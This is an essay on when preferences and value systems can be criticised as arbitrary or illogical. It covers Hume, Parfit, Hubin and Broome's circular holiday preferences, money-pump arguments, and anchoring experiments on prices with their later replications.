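# Arbitrary Preferences and Subjective Value: When a Value System Can Be Criticised

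## Background: what it means to call a preference arbitrary, illogical or subjective

A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another, such as tea above coffee or a quiet life above a famous one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference belongs to somebody, which separates "Ann prefers tea" from the impersonal claim that tea is better. Economists usually start from the preferences people have and work out what follows from them. Philosophers also ask whether the preferences themselves deserve criticism. A very common criticism, in both philosophy and everyday argument, is that a preference is arbitrary. The word covers at least four separate complaints, and people tend to confuse all four with a different charge, that a preference is illogical.

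Suppose that things matter to an agent only because the agent values them. Stamps matter to a collector because the collector cares about them, and they would not matter if nobody did. It is then hard to see how any preference could be arbitrary. Calling a preference arbitrary means judging it by a standard and finding that the standard does not support it. But if all value comes from valuing, the only standards available are the agent's other preferences, and some preferences do not rest on any others. So it seems that either every value system is ultimately arbitrary or none is.

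### Subjectivism, objectivism and basic desires

The puzzle rests on a form of subjectivism, the view that an agent's reasons ultimately come from what that agent desires or values. "Reasons" here means normative reasons, which count in favour of an action or attitude rather than merely explaining it. Tiredness may explain why a father shouted at his children without counting in favour of shouting. Objectivists hold that some things give reasons whatever the agent desires or values. In *Rationality and reasons*, Parfit (2001) draws much the same distinction between "desire-based" and "value-based" theories, and judges that desire-based theories had more adherents at the time.

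David Sobel's *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons* (2019) starts from matters of taste, such as loving Lagavulin whisky or preferring flannel pyjamas to cotton ones. Nothing about flannel requires anyone to prefer it, yet a person who does prefer it has a reason to buy it. Objectivists have to explain why people's reasons differ here without appealing to their differing preferences. Subjectivists have difficulty with morality, because most people think that everyone has a reason to be decent, even those who do not care about decency.

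An objectivist can try to explain matters of taste as well. In The Secular Frontier's blog post *Do our reasons depend on our desires?*, Sue wants a pizza and has a reason to phone the pizza shop. The post attributes this reason not to her desire for a pizza but to the facts that she is hungry, she likes the taste of pizza, and phoning is an efficient way to get one. It is unclear how much this helps the objectivist, since Sobel counts liking something among the attitudes that subjectivists have in mind.

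Few subjectivists count every desire as it stands. Many idealise, which means they count what an agent would want under improved conditions, such as full information, instead of what the agent wants now. Idealisation removes desires that depend on mistakes, but it must still start from what the agent already wants.

The puzzle is about basic desires, which do not rest on another desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Donald Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, gives the example of a thirsty person at a drinking fountain. The desire for water is normally basic. The desire to turn the tap is derived, because it rests on the desire for water and the belief that turning the tap will produce some. Derived desires are easy to criticise. If the pipes are dry, the thirsty person has no reason to turn the tap. Whether a desire is basic depends on how it relates to the person's other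 desires now, not on its history. Hubin imagines a woman who has so often turned a tap and enjoyed a cool drink afterwards that she now wants to do it for its own sake. Her desire to turn taps is now basic, even though it grew out of thirst.

### Four senses of "arbitrary"

People sometimes call a value arbitrary because it is *ungrounded*, meaning that no further reason supports it. A man walking to the kitchen can explain that he wants a drink, but if asked why he wants a drink when he is thirsty, he may have nothing to add. Hubin thinks all basic desires are like this, including the desire to avoid pain. He says we can examine what caused them, what they are for and what they lead to, "but not the reasons for them". If he is right, every value system is arbitrary in this sense, so we can't use the complaint to distinguish bad ones from good ones. Objectivists disagree, because they think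 the nature of pain is itself a reason to want to avoid it.

An *arbitrary distinction* is a narrower fault: treating two things differently when no difference between them gives a reason to. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes a man who gives generously when a flood strikes people less than a mile from his home but gives nothing when the victims live a mile and a quarter away. The man does this because he cares far less about anyone beyond a mile, not because he wants a sensible limit on his spending. Many people care more about their neighbours than about strangers, and Parfit notes that few would call them irrational. This man's pattern of concern is arbitrary because nothing about the victims supports drawing a line at one mile.

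People who criticise a preference for its *arbitrary origin* object that its cause has nothing to do with the merits of what the person values. A woman might support a football club because her first flat happened to overlook its ground, though the view did not make the club any better. The tap-turner's desire has a similar history. But an accidental cause does not show that the thing valued is worthless, since people also find good friendships and good books by accident.

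Finally, a value is *contingent* if another consistent agent could lack it. The whisky drinker's neighbour may know just as much about Lagavulin, make no mistake, and not care for it. The philosopher Michael Smith, whom Sobel quotes, bases a general objection to subjectivism on this. He argues that agents might have begun with "any old set of desires", and that however carefully they reflect, the outcome depends on where they began. He concludes that such a starting point is too arbitrary to have any authority.

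Sobel answers with Plato's *Euthyphro*, which is usually read as showing that God's attitudes could not make an act right or wrong. The lesson is persuasive for morality because people are confident that torturing babies for fun would be wrong whatever God thought of it. Nobody is that confident about matters of taste such as pyjamas, where people expect preferences to differ and reasons to differ with them. Contingency therefore looks like a much weaker complaint about taste than about morals.

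Some arbitrary acts trouble nobody. A shopper who wants one can of soup and faces two identical cans has no reason to take one rather than the other. "Picking and Choosing" (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, calls this picking, and reserves "choosing" for taking an option because one prefers it. The shopper may even form a habit of always reaching left. Richard Pettigrew, in a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, points out that an observer who inferred a preference for left-hand cans would be wrong, because the shopper adopted the habit out of indifference. The shopper's act is arbitrary, but it expresses no preference. The man with the one-mile limit, by contrast, does have a preference, because he cares less about the people beyond that limit. Ullmann-Margalit points out in *Opting* that picking is defined by balanced reasons,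 and that reasons can balance even when a great deal is at stake.

### Illogical preferences

Preferences are illogical when they conflict with one another or when nothing could satisfy them. Arbitrariness is a separate property, and it is easy to find preferences that have only one of the two.

The man who helps only within a mile has consistent preferences, since he can satisfy all of them. Abelard Podgorski's *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025) uses preferences among fruits to make the same point. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples has inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason may be open to criticism, but not for inconsistency. Podgorski is correcting the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, who had treated the rule against arbitrary preferences as an elementary demand of consistency. The correction seems right, because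 a person can lack any reason for a preference without holding another preference that conflicts with it.

An example of the reverse case is a mathematician who wants to prove a conjecture because a proof would settle a dozen other questions, when, unknown to everyone, no proof is possible. Hubin points out that how we assess such a desire depends on whose beliefs we use. Trying to prove the conjecture makes sense given the mathematician's own beliefs, but given the facts, no action counts as a step towards the goal, so the desire doesn't support any action. The desire is illogical either way, in the sense that nothing could satisfy it, even though the mathematician has an excellent reason for wanting the proof.

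Preferences can also conflict when there is a good reason for each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example of Schumm's in which a woman compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and she finds the two green balls equally attractive, and likewise the two blue ones. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Each preference is based on a real difference between the boxes, but together they violate transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

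Philosophers distinguish structural rationality, which requires that a person's attitudes fit together without conflict, from substantive rationality, which requires that those attitudes be supported by the reasons there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives an example of each fault. A person is structurally irrational if they intend to buy groceries today, believe that this requires getting on a bicycle now, and do not intend to get on the bicycle. A person who intends to stake their life savings on a horse race may be entirely coherent, but there are strong reasons against the bet, which makes the intention substantively irrational.

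One can spot structural faults without taking a view on anything else. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate, a socialist and an anarchist can agree that he has gone wrong while disagreeing about which belief he should drop. Substantive criticism, however, depends on a judgement about what the reasons are. So a subjectivist can call preferences illogical without difficulty, but anyone who calls a distinction arbitrary needs some account of where reasons come from. Philosophers also use the terms differently. Some, including John Broome, think that only structural faults should be called failures of "rationality", whereas Parfit calls a desire "irrational" whenever it is open to rational criticism of any sort.

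The distinction also blocks a quick argument for subjectivism, which infers that ends create reasons because it seems irrational to adopt an end and refuse the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Stephen Darwall's reply, which uses the example of a man who intends to kill someone as violently as possible and believes that a cleaver would be the most violent weapon, but does not intend to use one. His attitudes are inconsistent, but it does not follow that he has a reason to use the cleaver, since he could make them consistent just as well by giving up his intention to kill.

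### Hume and the scratched finger

The classic argument that basic desires are not open to rational criticism comes from David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to ...", to accept one's own ruin to spare a complete stranger some slight unease, or to prefer a good that one admits is the lesser.

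Part of Hume's argument is that reasoning alone cannot move anyone to act. Reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as mathematics does, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up an account to find out what sum will clear a debt, but the total would not move him to pay unless he wanted to clear it. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another does not move people who care about neither. Hume infers that reasoning alone cannot stop an action either, because only a contrary impulse could hold back a passion, and reasoning alone cannot produce one.

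The rest of the argument concerns what a passion is, a term Hume uses for desires as well as emotions. A belief represents the world, and is contrary to truth when it represents the world wrongly. A passion, according to Hume, is an "original existence" and represents nothing. An angry man's anger no more refers to some further object than his thirst does, or his being more than five feet tall, so the facts cannot contradict it. This is hard to believe of anger, because angry people are usually angry at someone about something. But the core of the argument does not depend on passions having no object, because a wish can be about rain without being made false by a dry day.

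Hume calls a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that will not achieve the end. Someone who longs for a fruit because they believe it is delicious stops longing for it when they learn that it is not. Even then, Hume says, the fault lies in the judgement and "not the passion, properly speaking". Where no false judgement is involved, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion. The person who would let the world burn to save a finger has therefore made no mistake, but cannot claim that reason supports their preference either.

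### Parfit's objection and Hubin's restatement

This argument concludes that a desire cannot be contrary to reason because it cannot be false, which follows only if reason deals solely with truth and falsehood. Parfit objects that it deals with more: "Besides theoretical there is practical rationality." People have reasons for acting as well as for believing, and a desire is open to criticism if it gives its owner no reason to act. Parfit adds that the reason for acting is usually a feature of the thing desired rather than the desire itself. A person reads a book, for example, because it is witty or because it explains the causes of a war. There would then be no reason to desire something that has no feature worth wanting. Followers of Hume may refuse to call such a desire "irrational", but if they admit that it gives no good reason for acting, they disagree with Parfit only about the word.

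Hubin thinks the objection defeats the argument but not the position. The argument could be defended by saying that irrational actions always come from irrational beliefs, so that practical rationality is just theoretical rationality applied to action. Hubin rejects this defence with the case of a gambler who cares only about winning and knows that each spin is independent of the last, but bets as though earlier spins affected later ones. The betting is irrational even though none of the gambler's beliefs are. So practical rationality exists in its own right, as Parfit said.

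The gambler, however, is wrong about the means. In Hubin's restatement, a "Neo-Humean" can accept this kind of criticism and even extend it to basic desires by looking at their effects. A desire to watch the late show every night may wreck things that the viewer cares about more, which gives the viewer a reason to get rid of it. But that reason comes from the viewer's other desires, and until the desire to watch is gone, it still gives the viewer some reason to switch on the television. Hubin denies only that a basic desire that is logically possible to satisfy could be "rationally impotent", meaning that it gives no reason to act.

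Hubin calls arbitrariness "a relative notion". Whether a pain is mine or yours may make no difference from the moral point of view, but it makes all the difference from the point of view of prudence. A critic who calls a basic preference arbitrary therefore has to name a point of view and show that reason requires everyone to adopt it. Having a standard proves little, because for any set of desires, somebody can construct a standard that condemns it. If the critic replies that the chosen standard is not arbitrary, Hubin asks what it is non-arbitrary relative to.

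Podgorski describes another reply open to subjectivists. If people have a reason to prefer whatever better satisfies their desires, then caring about a difference is enough to make it matter for the person who cares, and a preference can supply its own reason. The man with the one-mile limit has a reason to favour those inside it, namely that he cares more about them. The charge of arbitrariness succeeds only if rationality demands reasons for preferences and desires alone cannot provide them. Podgorski observes that many popular views about reasons deny one or the other.

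Hubin does not claim to have proved that basic desires are immune to criticism, only that the critics considered have failed to show otherwise. Hubin's reply to them has a weak spot. Hubin judges the gambler irrational for failing to take suitable means to an end, without first asking whether the gambler wanted to be the sort of person who takes suitable means. If that standard applies to agents whatever they want, then at least one standard does not depend on anyone's endorsement, and an objectivist can ask why the rule against arbitrary distinctions should not be another. A Neo-Humean will answer that the gambler's standard only connects a person's ends with that person's actions, while a rule against arbitrary distinctions is used to evaluate the ends themselves.

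## Preferences that run in a circle: a holiday example

A follower of Hume who refuses to criticise any single basic desire can still criticise a combination of preferences. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, calls this position moderate Humeanism. An extreme Humean thinks a person may rationally have any set of preferences, while a moderate Humean thinks some preferences cannot rationally be held together. Suppose you prefer the train's destination to the bus's and do not mind which you ride. It would then be irrational to prefer taking the bus. Moderate Humeans also accept rules of consistency, which seem to let subjectivists call preferences illogical without judging what anyone should want. Broome argues that the position collapses, starting with the example of a man choosing a holiday.

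### Maurice and transitivity

Maurice first appears in Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, retells his story. If Maurice has to choose between Rome and mountaineering in the Alps, he chooses Rome. Between Rome and staying at home, he chooses home. But between home and mountaineering, he chooses mountaineering. Let R, M and H stand for the three holidays, and let "X ≻ Y" mean that Maurice prefers X to Y. Then:

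R ≻ M, H ≻ R, M ≻ H.

Like the woman with the Christmas ornaments, Maurice violates transitivity. He prefers home to Rome and Rome to the mountains, so he should prefer home to the mountains, but he prefers the mountains to home. Any two of these preferences are consistent, and his problem comes only from holding all three at once. This differs from wanting something impossible, because he could have any of the three holidays.

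One reason to think this is a fault is that Maurice's preferences can't guide him when all three holidays are available. Whichever he picks, he prefers one of the others. A possible reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that preferences can matter without guiding choices. For instance, people prefer some lottery results to others, although nobody gets to choose the result. The same entry reports a more radical argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compares preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length meant, and Davidson thinks the same is true of "preferred to". But this argument may not show that Maurice's preferences are irrational. If transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, perhaps his pattern of choices reveals no clear preferences at all.

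### Taking Maurice's money

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, which develops an idea of Frank Ramsey's from the 1920s. Suppose Maurice holds a ticket for the mountain trip and will pay £10 to swap any holiday for one he prefers. A travel agent offers him Rome instead of the mountains, then a holiday at home instead of Rome, then the mountain trip instead of home, and he pays £10 each time. He now has the ticket he started with and is £30 poorer, and the agent can begin again.

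Maurice might escape by refusing to pay for anything, however much he prefers it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, replies that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so the swap should be worth giving up some amount, perhaps tiny, of money or something else they care about.

A more serious objection is that Maurice could see what was coming. Gustafsson accepts that this defeats the standard version of the argument. If the agent can take Maurice's money only by knowing something that Maurice doesn't, the loss may show ignorance instead of irrationality. So suppose that Maurice knows about all three offers in advance, and that the dealing stops as soon as he refuses one. He can then reason backwards from the last offer:

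- If he reached the last offer, he would be holding the holiday at home, and he would pay to swap it for the mountains.
- Swapping Rome for home would therefore really take him to the mountains, £30 poorer. He prefers Rome, so he would refuse that swap.
- Swapping the mountains for Rome would therefore leave him with Rome for £10, which he prefers to the mountains. He accepts.

Maurice pays once, goes to Rome and has no cause for complaint. Philosophers call this way of reasoning backward induction.

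Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works even on people who reason like this, because the exploiter keeps making offers after a refusal. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out a weakness in that pump. It assumes that the victim would stay rational, and would trust themselves to stay rational, even in situations they could reach only by choosing irrationally. Someone who has just chosen irrationally might reasonably doubt that they will choose better next time. This problem disappears if the choice that backward induction recommends also ends the trading.

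Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump" has this feature. In Maurice's case, the agent would first ask him for £10 to keep the mountain ticket he already has. If he pays, the dealing ends. If he refuses, the agent offers a free swap for a holiday at home. If he refuses that too, the agent finally offers a free swap for Rome.

Maurice would accept Rome at the last stage, because he prefers it to the mountains. If he refused the holiday at home, he would therefore go to Rome, and since he prefers home to Rome, he would accept home. So if he refused to pay the £10, he would stay at home. But he prefers the mountains to home, and we can suppose he does so by more than £10, so he pays £10 for a ticket he already owned. He does this even though he knew about every offer and could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing all three.

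Maurice could keep his £10 by resolving to refuse every offer. But at the last stage he would have to turn down a free trip to Rome and go to the mountains, although he prefers Rome and nothing else is then at stake. Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to do at any point depends only on the options still open. Someone who thinks it can be rational to stick to a plan for its own sake will reject this assumption, and therefore the argument.

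Travel agents rarely behave like this, but that doesn't affect the argument. Gustafsson holds that whether a person is rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet. The argument is against Maurice's preferences, not his decision to pay the £10, which is sensible given those preferences.

### What consistency leaves open

Suppose Maurice gives up his preference for the mountains over home. He now has a transitive ranking, with home first, Rome second and the mountains last. A theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 describes what follows if his preferences are also consistent when chance is involved. It has four conditions:

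- *Completeness*: for any two options, he prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: the rule already described.
- *Independence*: if he prefers one gamble to another, he still does after someone mixes each with the same chance of the same third outcome.
- *Continuity*: if he prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B in his eyes, and some other gamble between them is worse.

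If Maurice's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each outcome such that he prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Suppose Maurice is indifferent between going to Rome for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of home and a 30% chance of the mountains. If we give home a utility of 1 and the mountains 0, Rome must get 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is only a convention. Multiplying every utility by 50 and adding 10 gives home 60, Rome 45 and the mountains 10, which represents the same preferences. If u represents his preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zero points and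 different sizes of degree. On all of these utility scales, Rome lies 70% of the way from the mountains to home.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires all four conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many think rationality does not require completeness, because a person need not have an opinion about every pair of options. Gustafsson thinks money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds only something close to a money pump for continuity.

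Accepting all four doesn't commit anyone to ranking particular outcomes high. A traveller who gives the mountains 1, Rome 0.3 and home 0 is as consistent as Maurice. So is Hume's man if he gives the destruction of the world 1 and the scratching of his finger 0, as long as his other preferences fit. Neither of them can defend a preference by pointing to the numbers, because the utilities only summarise what the person prefers. Home has a higher utility for Maurice because he prefers it, not the other way round.

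### Splitting one outcome into two

So far, it seems that Maurice was inconsistent and had to change. But Smartt adds a detail from Broome's story that seems to clear him. Maurice is trying to become less cowardly, and he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. There is nothing cowardly about staying at home when the alternative was Rome. So "home" really covers two outcomes: staying at home without having turned down the mountains (H1), and staying at home having turned them down (H2). Maurice's preferences are now

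H1 ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H2,

and there is no circle. Transitivity does require him to prefer H1 to M, but nobody can offer him that choice, because offering him the mountains turns staying at home into H2. Gustafsson calls a preference "non-practical" when no possible choice corresponds to it.

This redescription is more than wordplay because it affects what Maurice will do in the original money pump. He pays £10 to swap the mountains for Rome. But when the agent offers him the holiday at home, he has already given up the mountains, so staying at home would be cowardly. He therefore keeps Rome and loses no more money. If he went round the whole circle anyway, we would have good reason to doubt that concern about cowardice explained his preferences.

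In other cases, redescription looks reasonable. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a host lets a guest choose between two pieces of fruit and eats the other one. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. These choices run in a circle only if we ignore what the guest leaves for the host, and few people would think the guest irrational. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) treats redescription as a general strategy for defending the axioms against such cases.

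The trouble is that the strategy works too well. Suppose we label every outcome with the option that the person turned down to get it. Maurice's three holidays become six outcomes, such as "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains". His original preferences are now:

- home instead of Rome ≻ Rome instead of home
- Rome instead of the mountains ≻ the mountains instead of Rome
- the mountains instead of home ≻ home instead of the mountains

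No outcome appears on more than one line. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, so it does not constrain these preferences. Labelling outcomes this way would remove any circle from anybody's choices between pairs of options. Transitivity would still apply to non-practical preferences, but a person could always choose those to satisfy it. Broome warns that if such splitting is always allowed, transitivity will "truly be an empty condition".

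Splitting outcomes would also defeat the Upfront Money Pump. Maurice could treat "the mountains for £10 when I could have kept them for nothing" as a special outcome and rank it below staying at home. Gustafsson answers that some rule must limit how finely we divide outcomes, or every sequence of choices will count as rational.

### Where to stop splitting

Broome proposes two possible rules. Under the principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the rational requirement of indifference, we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, but a person must be indifferent between two of them unless they differ in such a way. Both rules assume that some differences are too slight or irrelevant to justify a preference. Sullivan defends a similar principle of non-arbitrariness, on which a prudentially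 rational person's preferences are not sensitive to arbitrary differences.

Either rule would make transitivity constrain preferences again. Suppose Maurice has to be indifferent between H1 and H2. Under the redescription, he prefers H1 to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to H2. By transitivity he must then prefer H1 to H2, which the requirement forbids. To avoid both the circle and the forbidden preference, he has to change how he ranks the holidays.

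Smartt presents Broome as holding that Maurice should be indifferent between H1 and H2, whereas Mamou reports that Broome leaves open whether Maurice is rational. The rule doesn't settle whether he should be indifferent, because someone who thinks cowardice is worth avoiding will see a difference between the two outcomes that could easily support a preference.

Gustafsson takes this more lenient view, on which it is plausible that Maurice may care about whether he is a coward, but not about which option he turned down in itself. We should therefore describe H1 as "staying at home without being a coward", and Maurice could face a real choice between that and the mountains. Perhaps he has just returned from a harder climb, so nobody could think him cowardly for resting. If he then prefers to stay at home, his ranking is transitive. If he still prefers the mountains, his preferences form a circle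 that cowardice can't explain, and a travel agent could in principle exploit it.

The philosopher Jamie Dreier offers a different reply. He thinks there is a fact about what Maurice prefers, so redescribing Maurice's preferences doesn't help if the new description is false. As Mamou explains, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because of how that choice relates to the alternative of staying at home. If so, his preferences are in order, but if he hadn't noticed the circle, or noticed and didn't care, he is irrational. A sign that his preferences are in order is that he prefers "home when the alternative was Rome" to the mountains, even though he can never choose between them.

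This requires preferences to be more than dispositions to choose. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts for convenience a definition common in economics, on which preferring A to B means that you would choose A if offered both. That definition doesn't fit a preference between options that nobody could offer together. Dreier's question makes more sense if a preference is a judgement or attitude that explains choices. Most philosophers now understand preferences this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

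Mamou objects that Dreier's test gives the wrong results. Mamou's example is Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Her preferences seem reasonable, yet there is no reason to think she prefers "home when the alternative was Rome" to the mountains. Another woman, Alanis, is just like Mauricette except that she does have that preference, so she passes the test. But that preference has nothing to do with the homesickness that explains why her preferences run in a circle.

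These cases count against the particular question more than against Dreier's basic idea. Mauricette divides Rome, rather than home, into two outcomes. She ranks "Rome when the alternative was the mountains" first, then the mountains, then home, and "Rome when she could have stayed at home" last. A better test would ask about the outcome that the person divides. Mamou considers such an amendment, but complains that people might have to compare a great many impossible pairs of options before they could count as rational. That is a fair complaint about asking people to prove their consistency, but it is less clear that it matters to whether they are consistent.

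### Does inconsistency depend on arbitrariness?

Broome's rules are a problem for moderate Humeans because the rules can make a single preference irrational, which a Humean can't accept. Under these rules, if nothing about H1 and H2 could support preferring one to the other, preferring H1 is irrational even if it fits perfectly with everything else Maurice wants. But Broome thinks that without such a rule, transitivity places no limits on the choices people actually face. He concludes that the moderate Humean must "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

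If this is right, structural and substantive criticism are not fully separate. Ravi's beliefs about taxes contradict each other whatever one thinks about taxation. Maurice's preferences contradict each other only if the two ways of staying at home count as the same for the purposes of rationality. Whether someone finds a conflict therefore depends on whether they think avoiding cowardice is a good reason to distinguish the two. A critic would need a view about which distinctions are arbitrary before calling Maurice illogical.

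Dreier's reply suggests that this goes too far. The critic first needs to know how Maurice himself distinguishes the outcomes, which is a question about his psychology, not about what is worth caring about. If he sees no difference between the two ways of staying at home, his preferences are circular on his own terms. Mamou defends the moderate Humean similarly. Decision theory starts from a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, and it does not assess whether the agent is right to find those things relevant. Even under the correct description, an agent's preferences can still violate transitivity.

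This defence has a drawback. Imagine a traveller who makes the same choices as Maurice but has no interest in courage. He cares, for its own sake, whether he turned down Rome or the mountains, and he prefers one way of staying at home to the other. On Dreier's view he is consistent. Broome's rules would count him as irrational only if we judge that the difference he cares about does not justify a preference. The complaint against him is that he draws an arbitrary distinction, and calling him inconsistent adds nothing to it. So Broome's argument succeeds against critics who want to use transitivity to condemn people like him while staying neutral about values, but not against a moderate Humean who is content to call him strange.

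Even if we accept Broome's rules, they rule out far fewer preferences than an objectivist might hope. They rule out the preference of the man who helps flood victims only within a mile of his home, provided that an extra quarter of a mile is no reason to care less. But they don't settle whether Maurice should prefer Rome or home. They also allow the preference of Hume's man, because a scratched finger and a destroyed world obviously differ in ways that could support a preference. If he is making a mistake, it is that he prefers the wrong one, and a rule about when to be indifferent can't show that.

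## Prices that follow a random number

Preferences can fit together well, unlike Maurice's, and still begin with an accident, as some well-known experiments on prices seem to show. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) had people look at a meaningless number and then say how much they would pay for some ordinary goods. People with higher numbers offered more, so their prices seem to have an arbitrary origin.

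### Wine, keyboards and social security numbers

At the first meeting of a market research course, the researchers showed 55 MBA students a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, an ordinary wine, a better wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. The average shop price was about $70, but nobody mentioned shop prices. Each student took the last two digits of their social security number, an identification number issued by the US government, and treated them as a price. A student whose number ended in 34 had to say whether they would buy each product for $34. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product.

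The students had a reason to answer honestly, because some of the sales would really happen. If a sale depended on a student's stated maximum, the researchers would draw a price at random, and the student would buy at that price if it was no higher than her maximum. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth $20 to a student. If she states $30, she may have to buy it for $25, and if she states $10, she may miss the chance to buy it for $15.

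Students with above-median numbers stated prices 57% to 107% higher than students with below-median numbers. For the keyboard, the fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered $55.64 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.09. But the relative prices were orderly, with more than 95% of the students offering more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

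Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have only a rough range of prices in mind. A student might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine, and between $10 and $50 for the better one. These ranges don't settle whether she should buy either bottle for $25. If she happens to say yes to the ordinary wine at that price, she sets a precedent, and to be consistent she must value the better wine at more than $25 too. Someone who remembered all their past choices and accepted transitivity would never violate transitivity, even if the first choice was an accident. So a consistent set of prices is poor evidence that the person had those preferences before anyone asked.

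### Annoying sounds and a poetry reading

The students may have been unsure how good the products were. To remove this uncertainty, the researchers switched to an unpleasant sound, which has no market price and which people can hear before they value it. They played a 30-second high-pitched scream to 132 people, then asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of various lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

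Another version used social security numbers and sounds ten times as long. Among these 90 students, those with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. The students also ranked the sound against ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, but the numbers had no detectable influence on how annoying they ranked it. In a smaller experiment, 44 students chose between the sound and having a finger squeezed in a vise, and again the numbers they had seen made no significant difference.

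The effect also appears when no money is involved. The researchers offered 59 people a choice between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. On average, people who had first considered one minute of the sound would put up with 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, went further and asked whether people always know if an experience is good or bad. In Mark Twain's novel, Tom gets his friends to pay for a turn at whitewashing a fence by treating the chore as a privilege. The researchers used a reading of Walt Whitman's poetry by Ariely instead. They asked 75 of his students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and another 71 whether they would attend if they were paid $2. They then told everyone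 that the reading would be free. Of the students asked about paying, 35% were interested in attending, compared with 8% of those asked about being paid.

The students may have taken the question as a clue to how good the reading would be. So in a later experiment, 81 students first heard a minute of it. Whether the last digit of their social security number was odd or even determined which question they answered, and they could see both questions on the page. Of those asked about paying, 49% would attend for free, compared with 9% of the others. Ariely and colleagues chose the reading because it was ambiguous, and they accept that some experiences are plainly good or plainly bad.

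### How large is the effect?

In psychology, an anchor is a number that pulls later judgements towards it. Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the size of the original anchoring effects on prices. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the shopping experiment in a laboratory with 78 students, using random numbers from a computer. The table compares the average prices that people with the lowest and highest numbers offered for the four most similar products.

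| Product | Ariely and colleagues: lowest fifth | Highest fifth | Fudenberg and colleagues: numbers 0–19 | Numbers 80–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | $30.70 | $28.31 |
| Trackball or mouse | $8.64 | $26.18 | $16.75 | $12.87 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | $7.70 | $6.25 |
| Chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | $4.82 | $4.19 |

In the second study, people with high numbers offered slightly less, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Fudenberg and colleagues also ran two experiments in which 79 people each stated selling prices. In each experiment, the correlation was significant for only one product out of six. They found no significant correlation in an experiment on lottery tickets with 108 people. They concluded that anchoring is real but small, partly because, for every product in the first selling experiment, people with the highest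 numbers asked for at least slightly more than those with the lowest.

The experiment with sounds has replicated somewhat better. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated it in 2014 with 116 people, and the group with the higher anchor asked for 29% more, compared with about 50% more in the original. That figure comes from a review of 19 studies in Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, which also reports a new experiment. In it, 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, then gave the lowest price at which they would sell a bottle of wine. People with above-median rolls asked for €6.07 on average, and those with below-median rolls asked for €5.79. The difference was not significant, although the sample was easily large enough to detect the effect the researchers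 expected.

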